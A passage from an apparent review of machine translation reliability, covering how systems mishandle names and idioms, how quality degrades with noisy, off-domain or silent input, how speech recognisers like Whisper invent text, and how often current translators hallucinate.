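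Even with the correct entry, the best average across all ten languages was 89.1 per cent. Conia and colleagues give two reasons. Some systems ignored a supplied name that looked nothing like the English one and translated the English literally. Others used the name but failed to adapt it to the grammar of the sentence. Part of the shortfall may also be valid names missing from the annotators' lists. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) also found that supplying names was not enough, so its system makes the model check its own draft for the correct name and overall quality. The system scored 88.5, about the same as other GPT-4o systems with the correct entries, so it's unclear how much the extra check helped.

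*REBEAL* (2026) offers newer evidence from three collections of translations in which annotators marked name errors separately. These made up 16.5 per cent of system errors from Hebrew into English, but only 1.4 per cent from English into Spanish. Human translators also made name errors, which accounted for 7.4 per cent of their errors from English into Spanish. These shares do not show how often a system gets a name wrong. The annotators' ratings do suggest that name errors tend to be serious. They rated 38.2 per cent of the Hebrew–English name errors and all fifteen of the English–Spanish ones as major, compared with just one of several thousand style errors in an English–German set.

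### When the meaning is not in the words

A phrase is compositional if its meaning follows from the meanings of its words and how they combine. Most phrases are compositional, but idioms typically are not. Knowing the words "skin" and "teeth" does not help anyone work out that "by the skin of your teeth" means "only just".

Many idioms can also be literal. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) contrasts sailors who "were at sea" with a student at culinary school who "felt at sea". A system has to tell from the context which sense applies and, if it is figurative, know what the idiom means. A human translator would then look for an equivalent idiom or, more often, paraphrase.

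Dankers and colleagues tested how neural translation systems handled idioms, using about 37,000 English sentences and seven European target languages. A program labelled a translation "word for word" if it contained a literal translation of at least one key word from the idiom, and "paraphrase" if it did not. The systems distinguished figurative from literal uses, but far too rarely. Depending on the language, they translated 76 to 82 per cent of figurative uses word for word, compared with 91 to 95 per cent of literal uses of the same expressions.

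The labels are rough, because a paraphrase could be wrong and a word-for-word translation could be right if both languages share the idiom. But such coincidences are unlikely to account for more than three-quarters of the cases.

The researchers also examined the systems' attention weights. When a system paraphrased a figurative idiom, its encoder linked the idiom's words more strongly to each other and less strongly to the rest of the sentence, as though they formed one unit. The decoder then put less attention on the idiom's noun in the source and more on the marker at the end of the source sentence, which probably carries little information. These patterns were weaker when the system translated a figurative idiom word for word, which means it processed the idiom more like an ordinary phrase.

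The first widely used LLM translators were less literal. For "He survived by the skin of his teeth", a neural system wrote *Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents*, a word-for-word translation, while GPT-3 wrote *Il a survécu de justesse* ("he only just survived"). In *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023) checked whether this was typical. They measured, among other things, the percentage of source words with no matching word in the translation, which tends to be higher in freer translations. On 5,712 English sentences containing idioms, it was 18.1 per cent for a GPT-3-series model and 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's translator.

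The difference between the two kinds of system was also larger for idioms than for names or random descriptive phrases. Raunak and colleagues acknowledge that a less literal translation is not necessarily more accurate. The GPT model did score higher on their automatic quality measure for idioms, but such measures have problems with figurative language.

### Idiom benchmarks since 2025

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, had nine systems translate 100 Chinese texts into English. Native Chinese speakers fluent in English then classified how each system had handled the idiom. GPT-4 did best and still made errors in 28 per cent of cases. Across all nine systems, 452 of the 900 translations contained an error:

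| Error | Number | Example output | What it should have conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 128 | Asking too many questions will only bring them problems | The problems are for the person asking |
| Partial translation | 105 | there is no place to stay | There is a place to stay elsewhere |
| Literal translation | 90 | I have no merits in this life | The speaker lives in poverty |
| Idiom left out | 74 | four other passengers on board, including the snake | The snake was unwelcome |
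| Other or several errors | 55 | | |

The totals combine strong and weak systems, which failed in different ways. Google Translate often translated idioms literally, in 36 per cent of cases on social media. The errors of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were mostly mistranslations and partial translations, although GPT-4o also sometimes translated idioms literally in general web text. Both GPT models translated more than 80 per cent of the idioms correctly in news but only about half in web text. These percentages are approximate because there were 25 texts from each source.

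A test of marketing emails gave different results. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) asked 75 native speakers of 15 languages to rate translations by seven LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models often translated the pun "will you brie mine?" as "be my cheese", which gave the paper its title. On a scale from 0 to 3, idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45, compared with 2.20 for references to holidays.

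The models also left idioms in English more often than any other type of item. The averages cover only the items that a model translated. The emails contained four idioms, so the result could depend heavily on which four they were.

*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose an idiom's equivalent in another language from four options, without any surrounding sentence. The wrong options were a literal translation, an idiom that shared a word with the literal translation, and an idiom with the opposite meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 65.1 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 61.5 per cent with extended reasoning and 52.7 per cent without it. Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 29.0 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The most common error was choosing the literal translation.

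This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that GPT-4's errors were mostly not literal, because the test gave idioms without any context to rule out the literal reading and always offered that reading as an option. The answer key is also imperfect. Three LLMs judged samples from all the language pairs except Chinese–English and considered, on average, only 68.5 per cent of the matched idioms fully equivalent.

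The newest translation systems in these studies date from 2025, so the scores probably understate how well current systems perform. They are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they fail.

### Does a literal idiom look odd?

Translating an idiom literally is sometimes the safer kind of failure, because a reader might notice that the sentence makes no sense. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) gives literal and idiomatic translations of the same English sentences. Its literal Spanish version of "That name doesn't ring a bell" is *Ese nombre no toca una campana*, which means that the name does not ring a physical bell. A Spanish reader would see that something had gone wrong, and might even guess what.

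But the same collection includes a man who "got cold feet right before the wedding". The literal Spanish translation gave him *pies fríos*, and a reader could easily conclude that his feet were physically cold. A literal translation looks odd only if its literal meaning does not fit the context, and some idioms describe ordinary situations.

Everyday phrases can mislead in the same way. Raunak and colleagues report that Microsoft's translator turned "You're welcome, one moment please" into German as *Sie sind willkommen, einen Moment bitte*. The German is a believable greeting, but the speaker was replying to thanks. The Chinese speaker who had "no merits in this life" sounds modest, and nothing in the English suggests poverty. Yang and colleagues define a literal error as one that is coherent with its surroundings, so we can't assume that readers would notice the 90 literal errors they found.

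Readers often can't tell from the translation alone that a name or idiom is wrong. Almost any title fits into "What is the plot of …?", so the sentence doesn't help a reader check the name. Wrong paraphrases and omissions are also hard to notice. A reader who learns that a snake was on board has no reason to suspect that an adjective is missing. Some errors are easier to spot, such as a name left in an unfamiliar script.

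All of this rests on examples, because the raters in both human studies of idioms could read the source. They could judge whether a translation was right, but not what someone who saw only the translation would notice. Scoring rules can also hide how noticeable an error is. One rubric in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) gives the same lowest mark to a translation that ignores the idiom, mistranslates it or renders it literally. Van Doren and colleagues removed the models' English explanatory notes before raters saw the translations. This kept the comparison fair, but the benchmark would not have recorded any warning that an idiom was hard to translate.

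Still, the evidence suggests that failures have become harder to see as systems have improved. The older neural systems translated most idioms word for word, and at least some of the results must have looked strange. GPT-4 made fewer errors than the other systems in the Chinese test, but most of its errors were of kinds that read normally. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found something similar in text chosen for its difficulty. Only about 10 per cent of three models' errors were problems of fluency or style, and most of the rest concerned accuracy or terminology.

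### Do scores or confidence fall?

The model might be less confident when it misreads a name or an idiom, even if the reader notices nothing. The benchmarks above can't show whether this happens because they score only finished translations. The attention patterns found by Dankers and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, since the systems processed misread idioms much as they processed ordinary phrases. But attention patterns don't measure confidence, and those were small neural systems from several years ago.

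There is better evidence on separate programs that score translations, but it is mostly discouraging. One such program, COMET, is trained to compare a translation with human ones. In the SemEval competition, a system that got 77.1 per cent of names correct had a COMET score of 91.8, while one that got 45.3 per cent correct scored 91.7. Across all the systems, the two measures rose together, but systems with nearly the same COMET score could differ greatly in how many names they got right.

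COMET did little better on cultural expressions. In *From Words to Worlds*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with human judgements of whether Chinese idioms, slang and culture-specific terms were translated correctly into English. COMET's correlation with the human judgements was 0.445, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for MetricX-QE, which works without a human translation, was only 0.246.

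Many scoring systems rate wrong, literal translations of idioms above correct, idiomatic ones. Marmonier and colleagues tested 21 systems that score translations without a human reference, using passages built from 163 English sentences and their paired translations into nine languages. The 2022 version of COMETKiwi gave the literal translations higher average scores in all nine languages, by between 6.5 and 44.9 per cent. Only three of the 21 systems consistently scored the idiomatic translations higher. One of them, the language model Gemma-4-31B with its reasoning mode on, gave the literal versions less than half the score of the idiomatic ones, so the bias is avoidable. Larger models generally had less of it, but size was not enough if a model had seen little text in the languages concerned.

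Even strong LLM judges have trouble with puns. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often credited literal French translations of English puns with wordplay they did not contain. Neither model could tell good human translations from literal ones when judging meaning and overall quality. Recent slang is also difficult, according to *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), because it is often missing from the LLM judge's training text. If an expression is missing from the training text of both the translator and the judge, the judge is unlikely to catch a mistranslation.

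## How can one test what a system does as its input gets worse?

To find out whether a system's quality falls gradually or collapses, researchers take input that it translates well, make it worse in a controlled way, and compare the outputs. Tests of new words, names and idioms can't show this, because each covers one kind of difficulty at whatever level the chosen examples have. Another reason to make the input worse is that, as *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) explains, hallucinations are rare in translations of clean text. Several teams therefore created artificial conditions in which they would be more common.

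### One extra word

The best-known test of this kind comes from the 2018 study by Katherine Lee and colleagues, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. Raunak and colleagues later used a simpler form:

1. Translate a sentence and compare the output with a human translation. Continue only if the score, called adjusted BLEU, is above 0.09.
2. Insert one common word at the start of the source sentence and translate it again.
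3. Compare the new output with the old output. If their adjusted BLEU is below 0.01, count a hallucination.
4. Repeat with each of 30 words, drawn at random from the 100 most common in the training text.

Adjusted BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and is based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The online tutorial *Hallucination* gives their weights as 1.0 and 0.8. Apart from BLEU's penalty for short outputs, the score is therefore p₁ × p₂^0.8, where p₁ is the share of words that match and p₂ the share of pairs. An output that shares 40 per cent of its words and 15 per cent of its pairs with the human translation scores about 0.09, so an output can count as "acceptable" even if most of its words do not match. A score below 0.01 means that the two outputs have almost nothing in common.

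Suppose a system translates *Der Zug fährt heute später ab* as "The train leaves later today" (a constructed example). Adding *und* ("and") to the start of the German sentence should hardly change the output. If the output becomes "Breakfast was excellent", the two translations share no words, so their word-overlap score is 0.

Lee's team tried common, rare and mid-frequency words, as well as punctuation, in several positions. According to the tutorial, they could make their main system hallucinate on 73 per cent of the test sentences when it always picked the most probable next token, and on 48 per cent when it considered several candidate translations at once. A small version of the Transformer, the design behind most current systems, hallucinated about 15 per cent of the time. These rates come from a deliberate search for a word that breaks the translation, so they are a poor guide to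 how often the systems hallucinate in ordinary use. Raunak and colleagues could make their system hallucinate in this way on only one of 100 randomly chosen training sentences, but on far more of the sentences it had memorised.

The damage also depends on which word is inserted. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a Romanian–English system that had translated 200 sentences well. Inserting the symbol for an unknown word damaged the translations much more than inserting the common Romanian word *e*, and the damage was greatest near the start of the sentence. The same symbol did much less damage to the translations of an Estonian–English system.

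Other researchers have changed the thresholds and the type of damage. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used thresholds of 20 and 3 BLEU points and inserted the unknown-word symbol into the partial translation instead of the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) also deleted letters and capitalised words at random, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Hallucination counts from these versions of the test aren't comparable.

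The test has a more basic weakness for our purposes, because new output can overlap little with the old output without being invented. The tutorial lists four kinds of output that Lee's team found: fluent text unrelated to the source, repetitive text, text left mostly in the source language, and output that jumps to the end of the sentence. A reader would notice untranslated German at once, but the test counts it the same as a fluent invention. The test can also miss inventions. A ten-word output that shares three words with the old one, including one adjacent pair such as "in the", scores about 0.05 and passes.

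### Noise in measured amounts

A second approach is to damage many words at once and increase the damage step by step. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swapped neighbouring letters, scrambled words partly or completely, and replaced letters with adjacent ones on the keyboard. They also inserted real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. One German–English system that used subwords scored 34.2 BLEU on clean text. It scored 3.4 when two letters were swapped in every word of four or more letters, and 10.7 when real mistakes replaced about 40 per cent of the words.

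They then gave three systems a German version of a well-known internet joke, which says that readers can understand scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. A German speaker who did not know the joke translated it without trouble. The systems all failed, but in different ways:

| System | Part of its English output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes single characters | "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" | Repetition |
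| Uses subwords | "splashed it kenie Rlloe in welcehr Reiehnfogle" | Copying |
| Builds words from their characters | "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling" | Invention and repetition |

The second output is obviously useless, but someone could still show it to a German speaker. The output about crude oil is harder to trace back to a sentence about spelling.

Artificial typos are easy to control but may not resemble what people write. Michel and Neubig (2018) therefore collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese for *MTNT* and paid professionals to translate them. Existing systems did badly on slang, misspellings and other features of the comments. But *MTNT* has no cleaned-up version of the comments, so a low score might be due to the spelling or to the unfamiliar subject and style.

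Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, used both methods. They damaged between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in a standard test set and scored the translations with COMET, giving it the clean source so that it judged each translation against the intended meaning. They then fitted a straight line to the loss of quality. Its slope estimates how many COMET points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are their French–English results for swapped letters, with the scores for Reddit comments:

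| System | Score on clean text | Slope | Score on Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 89.2 | −66.0 | 80.1 |
| NLLB (about 200 languages) | 89.3 | −20.8 | 80.7 |
| Tower (LLM tuned for translation) | 89.6 | −27.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5 | −5.9 | 84.7 |

On clean text, the systems score within half a point of each other, so those scores can't be used to predict how the systems respond to noise. The differences on Reddit are smaller than one would expect from the slopes, partly because only about 2 per cent of the English words in that collection are misspelt.

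To isolate the effect of real noise, Peters and Martins also translated social-media posts both as written and after correction by hand. From English into German, OPUS scored 6.5 points lower on an automatic quality measure when given the original posts instead of the corrected ones, while GPT-3.5 scored only 1.2 points lower.

They also measured fluency, using another language model to score how predictable the English output was. Both NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the noise increased. GPT-3.5's translations also remained accurate, but NLLB's lost much more of the meaning, and readers would see little sign of this in the English.

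GPT-3.5 is now out of date, and newer tests have paid more attention to which noise is realistic and what counts as a good translation of it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a program that imitates human typing errors at a chosen rate. The program picks longer words more often, then replaces, inserts, deletes or transposes letters, taking account of their position in the word. The language models tested responded differently to these errors than to simpler random ones, so a robustness score depends on how the testers produced the errors.

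*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares four collections of translated social-media text whose human translators followed different rules. In one collection they corrected stretched-out words, while in another they kept the stretching, so that *ouiii* became "yesss". Three LLMs scored better when their prompts included the rules the translators had followed. A lower score on noisy text may therefore reflect a difference in style rather than a failure to understand the text.

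### Text from another field

A sentence can be correctly spelt and still be unlike anything in the training text. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a neural and a statistical German–English system on medical text only, then tested both on medical text, software manuals, the Koran, laws and film subtitles. The neural system translated a subtitle meaning "but be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

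On medical text, the neural system scored 61.5 BLEU and the statistical one 58.4. On the four unfamiliar kinds of text, they averaged 11.7 and 11.8, but they tended to fail differently. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had produced them, rating fluency from the English alone and adequacy from the English and German together. On the unfamiliar text, 35 per cent of the neural system's translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4 per cent of the statistical system's.

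This was a small evaluation by a single annotator, but *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports similar results for neural systems on the same kinds of text, with 33 to 35 per cent hallucinations on unfamiliar text and 1 to 2 per cent on familiar text.

Unknown words explain only part of the problem. About 20 per cent of the words in the software manuals and 19 per cent of those in the Koran were absent from the medical training text, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on the manuals and only 1.1 on the Koran. The texts themselves could be translated. When Müller and colleagues trained a neural system on all five kinds of text, the average score on the four non-medical kinds rose to 35.4.

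### Input with no meaning, or in the wrong language

All the tests so far start from meaningful text. A harsher test would use meaningless text, such as *Grelb ontu fasp widdel*. Since no correct translation exists, any fluent statement in the output is an invention, and a tester can detect it without a human translation. The acceptable outputs are a copy, a blank, or a remark that the text is unreadable. Belinkov and Bisk came close to this when they completely scrambled every German word. Their three systems scored between 0.3 and 1.0 BLEU, but one cannot tell from a score near zero whether the systems copied the nonsense or made something up.

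Text in the wrong language is a less clear-cut test, because a multilingual system may detect that a Dutch sentence has been labelled as German and translate it correctly, which most users would welcome. A tester therefore has to record the labelled language and whether the system supports the actual one.

A more natural version of this test uses languages that the system covers poorly. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* ran Google Translate's output in various languages through an open translation system. Most of the bad translations either bore some resemblance to the original sentence or contained enough errors to show that the system could not handle the input. For two languages, however, the system generated stories that were not in the original.

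Missing text may be more likely than damaged text to cause hallucination. *Lius* (2026) presents a translator for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia, with examples of how it handles bad input. The system correctly translated *emudian*, a misspelling of the Indonesian for "then", but added hallucinated content when the input was incomplete. These are only selected examples, but the difference makes sense because a misspelt word still contains most of the evidence for its meaning, which is lost when the word is missing.

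### Silence, noise and speech

In speech translation, a speech recogniser often transcribes the audio first, and a machine translation system then translates the transcript. If the recogniser outputs a sentence that nobody said, the translation system receives clean, grammatical text with no sign that it is doubtful.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied such inventions in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. They used it to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for instance because they described violence or claimed a false authority. Inventions were more frequent for people whose recordings contained longer stretches without speech, a common symptom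 of aphasia.

In one of Koenecke's examples, the speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added a story in which "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people". A good translator working from this transcript would translate the invented story as faithfully as the rest.

Recordings without speech are a simpler test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript is empty, so any text is a hallucination. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings.

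The hallucination rate depends heavily on the recordings and on what researchers count. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the same version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9 per cent of 42 clips of room noise and 97 per cent of 600 clips of music. If a lone full stop also counts, both figures are 100 per cent. Zolkepli also searched two large collections of recordings for clear failures of recognition, and found them in 54.7 per cent of clips from a collection of unedited YouTube audio but only 0.4 per cent from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that its makers had already cut down to the speech. This kind of editing can remove from test data the conditions that cause the failures.

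Silence alone is not a sufficient test either, because a recogniser that never writes anything would pass. Zolkepli therefore also tested whether the systems could transcribe phrases that someone really had spoken:

| Version of Whisper | Writes words during silence | Recovers spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Original (large-v3) | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version, trained partly on non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
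| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malay version had started producing less text, even when people were speaking. For the best version, Zolkepli trained Whisper both on audio without speech and on synthetic recordings of the phrases it tended to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The model therefore had to learn when the phrases were actually spoken.

More recent recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, reports that four of them wrote text for 25 to 36 per cent of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5 per cent for the paper's new system. *MECAT* (2025) gives two silent clips to models that describe audio in words. A small Qwen model reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one clip, while Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that neither clip contained speech. Two clips are too few to establish a rate, but they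 show that at least one model could report silence when the task allowed that answer.

Work on speech translation has mostly measured the overall loss of quality. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems under nine conditions, including background chatter and other noise. It calculated the effect of noise as 100 × (Q_clean − Q_noisy) / Q_clean, where Q is an automatic quality score. Across all the conditions, the two-step systems were the most reliable, although the latest LLMs that process speech directly sometimes matched or beat them. The formula shows how much quality a system loses, but not what the user receives instead. The study also gave translations in the wrong language the worst possible score. Such translations are useless, but a user would immediately recognise them as failures.

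*FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) reports that hallucinations, mostly inserted text, substantially distorted scores for long recordings. The team used text-matching rules to remove hallucinated repetitions before scoring. This is a sensible way to improve the output, but repetition is also the kind of hallucination a reader would notice most easily.

### Equal scores, different failures

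Müller and colleagues' two medical systems had almost the same average score on unfamiliar text, but one hallucinated far more than the other. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske, 2024) shows that the usual measure in speech recognition, word error rate, also cannot distinguish recognisers that tend to hallucinate from those that do not. Adding random noise to the recordings did distinguish them, even when their error rates were similar.

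An average score can hide a large difference between systems. In a constructed example, two translation systems, A and B, receive text with more and more damaged words. Each output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so the average score is the share of correct outputs. System A usually fails by leaving a visible gap and system B by inventing something fluent, but both kinds of failure score 0.

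| Damaged words | Correct (A and B) | A: visibly faulty | A: invented | B: visibly faulty | B: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 88% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 40% | 70% | 27% | 3% | 5% | 25% |
| 60% | 45% | 50% | 5% | 6% | 49% |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 6% | 5% | 75% |

Systems A and B have the same average score at every level of damage, so Peters and Martins would calculate the same slope for both. The systems differ for a user who discards every visibly faulty translation and trusts the rest. With 60 per cent of the words damaged, system A leaves this user with 50 translations out of 100, of which 5 are invented. System B leaves 94, of which 49 are invented. Invented translations therefore make up 10 per cent of those the user trusts from A and 52 per cent from B.

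Both systems lose quality gradually, so they meet the first condition of graceful degradation equally well. Only A meets the second condition, which is that the user can see the failure. Real scorers give partial credit, so they could score the two systems differently, but they might favour the wrong one. A translation with a gap may well score lower than a fluent one with a false word in the same place.

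### What a test should record

A sound test has to record how each output fails, as well as its score. It should at least separate correct, visibly faulty and invented outputs, and preferably also copies, omissions, blanks and warnings. Someone who knows both languages has to judge whether the translation is correct, but someone who sees only the translation should judge whether the fault is visible. Müller and colleagues' method of judging fluency without the source comes close to this second judgement, though a fluent sentence can still look suspicious in context.

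The test also needs several levels of damage, starting with none. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Gemini with a two-step system at judging the sentiment of spoken sentences. Gemini was 2 percentage points more accurate on clean recordings, but 5.6 points less accurate when background chatter was as loud as the speaker. Someone who tested only clean speech would have chosen the less accurate system for a noisy room.

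How the scoring treats an empty output also matters. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) presents a set of deliberately awkward cases for automatic scorers, including empty outputs and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. Nishimwe and colleagues gave empty outputs a score of zero, so an empty output could never score higher than an invented one. The Korean test of new words had the same limitation, since abstaining could never score higher than making up a definition.

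Finally, the tester has to record the exact prompt, since it may have prevented the system from expressing doubt. LLMs sometimes refuse to translate, or they add other text around the translation. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that this interferes with automatic scoring. Researchers therefore often try to suppress the extra text. *TransClean* (2026) collected 66,000 translations from 12 LLMs, using three different prompts, to study what it calls noise in the output. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) defines a "clean translation rate", the share of outputs with no explanatory text and no text in the wrong language. Of the three prompts it compared, the one that told the model to "only output the target text" gave the cleanest results.

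This measure is useful for someone who wants to paste a translation into a document. But it would also count a remark such as "I don't recognise the third word" as noise, and a model that follows the prompt has to leave the remark out. If the model then guesses, the test can't show whether it would have flagged the uncertainty had the prompt allowed it.

One can run every test twice, once with a prompt that asks only for the translation and once with a prompt that lets the system mark anything it can't interpret. The second run should also include clean text, because a system that attached a warning to every sentence would catch every failure but be useless.

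## How often do current systems hallucinate?

On ordinary text in widely used languages, commercial LLMs from 2024 and 2025 hallucinated in about one translation in 3,000, and probably somewhat more often. In a few languages with very little training text, systems tested in 2026 still got a large share of sentences badly wrong. The reported rates of 33 per cent and more for widely used languages come from sentences on which models had already failed.

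### Sixteen million translations

The estimate of one in 3,000 comes from HalloMTBench, a collection of failed LLM translations that Wu and colleagues published in October 2025. They took 370,000 English sentences for each of eleven target languages, 4.07 million in total, from a translation competition and a large web crawl. All eleven languages have plenty of training text. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all the sentences, producing about 16 million translations.

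Three other LLMs then checked every translation. If at least two of them flagged it, it went to a team of five professional linguists, who confirmed 5,435 cases. The share is therefore:

5,435 / (4 × 4,070,000) ≈ 0.033 per cent, or about 1 in 3,000

The true rate is probably higher, because the linguists saw only what the LLM judges had flagged. The judges came from the same companies as three of the four translators, so judges and translators may have had some of the same weaknesses. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of failure. However, they measured agreement on the 5,435 confirmed cases, all of which the judges had flagged, so the figure can't show how many hallucinations the judges missed.

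The count could also be too high, because it includes untranslated text and text in the wrong language, which are not hallucinations in the sense used here. Wrong-language output made up 66.8 per cent of the cases from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a slightly larger share of those from GPT-4o-mini, whereas most of Qwen3-Max's cases were added content.

A few of the confirmed cases may not be errors. The example that Wu and colleagues give of Chinese output in place of Japanese is also valid Japanese. It consists of 小型武器 ("small arms"), which is the usual term in Japanese too, and two dates, which both languages write the same way. One in 3,000 is best read as a rough lower bound.

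The rate also varied between languages. Each language had about 1.48 million translations, so the counts convert as follows:

| Target language | Confirmed cases | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1,025 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Japanese | 784 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Vietnamese | 698 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Chinese | 51 | 1 in 29,000 |

The models often wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese, or Chinese instead of Japanese. Part of the variation therefore reflects how closely one language resembles another and has little to do with invented content.

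The rate also varied with the length of the text. It was highest, at about 0.24 per cent or 1 in 400, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, lowest for those of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that very short texts give the model too little context. Many chat messages are that short, so someone who uses a translator mainly for messages may see failures more often than the overall rate.

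### Rates on sentences chosen because models fail

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested 17 LLMs on only the source sentences that had produced the confirmed failures. GPT-4o-mini did best but still failed on 33.2 per cent of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did almost as well. Most of the others had failure rates of up to nearly 58 per cent, while Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, failed on 84 per cent.

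These are the figures people tend to repeat. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* covered them under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board". The article mentions that the test set was meant to stress the models, but a reader could easily take the heading to describe everyday translation.

One can correct for this by dividing the number of failures by the number of sentences in the original pool. GPT-4o-mini failed on about 1,800 of the selected sentences, or about 1 in 2,300 of the original 4.07 million. This is another low estimate, because the model would presumably also have failed on some sentences that the collection left out, but it is far below one in three.

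The selection of test inputs can also make models look too good. Wu and colleagues found hallucination rates close to zero for leading LLMs on older collections, which researchers had built from the failures of earlier neural translation systems. The same generation of models therefore hallucinates almost never or a third of the time, depending mainly on which systems' failures were used to build the test.

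*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of selection a rule. Volunteers submitted 3,456 texts, images and recordings they had found hard to translate, in 109 languages. The organisers accepted an example only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed and a human translation passed. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100 metres world record, and the systems used the Czech word for a female nurse. The language model Gemma 4 checked translations of a selection of 911 text-only examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43.7 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 34.5 per cent and Google Translate 2.9 per cent.

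Zouhar and colleagues state that these results do not estimate the quality a typical user would see. A system that passes 3 per cent of the examples may still translate most ordinary prose well. The results also don't measure hallucination, since using the wrong word for "nurse" is a mistranslation.

### Omissions, additions and marked passages

The rate depends on what counts as a failure, even on text not chosen for its difficulty. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes 5,000 translations of real-world text by the team's previous model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B. At least one accuracy problem appeared in 56 per cent of them, and 21.2 per cent omitted or added something. The team report that the new model cut omissions and additions by 74 per cent, which would leave them in about 5.5 per cent of translations.

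That is still more than 150 times the rate in HalloMTBench. The models and texts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of hallucination. Tencent's figure includes omissions, and its LLM judges marked minor problems as well as serious ones. Wu and colleagues counted an addition only if it introduced specific facts that were not in the source.

Marking the exact words that have no basis in the source gives a more precise count. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional translators check 350,959 samples for such words, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 samples in each of 38 language pairs. This is about a hundred times as many translations as Guerreiro and colleagues collected in 2022.

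### Languages with little training text

The clearest evidence on how training data affects hallucination comes from systems that are no longer current. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro et al., 2023) tested more than 100 translation directions. It concentrated on M2M-100, a family of neural systems covering 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a compact system derived from the largest M2M-100 model.

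The table gives the hallucination rates for Wikipedia sentences in 64 translation directions, all into or out of English. "Low-resource" languages have little translated text for training, and "high-resource" languages have a lot.

| System (parameters) | Low-resource, mean | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, mean | High-resource, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small (418 million) | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
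| M2M medium (1.2 billion) | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M large (12 billion) | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 (330 million) | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

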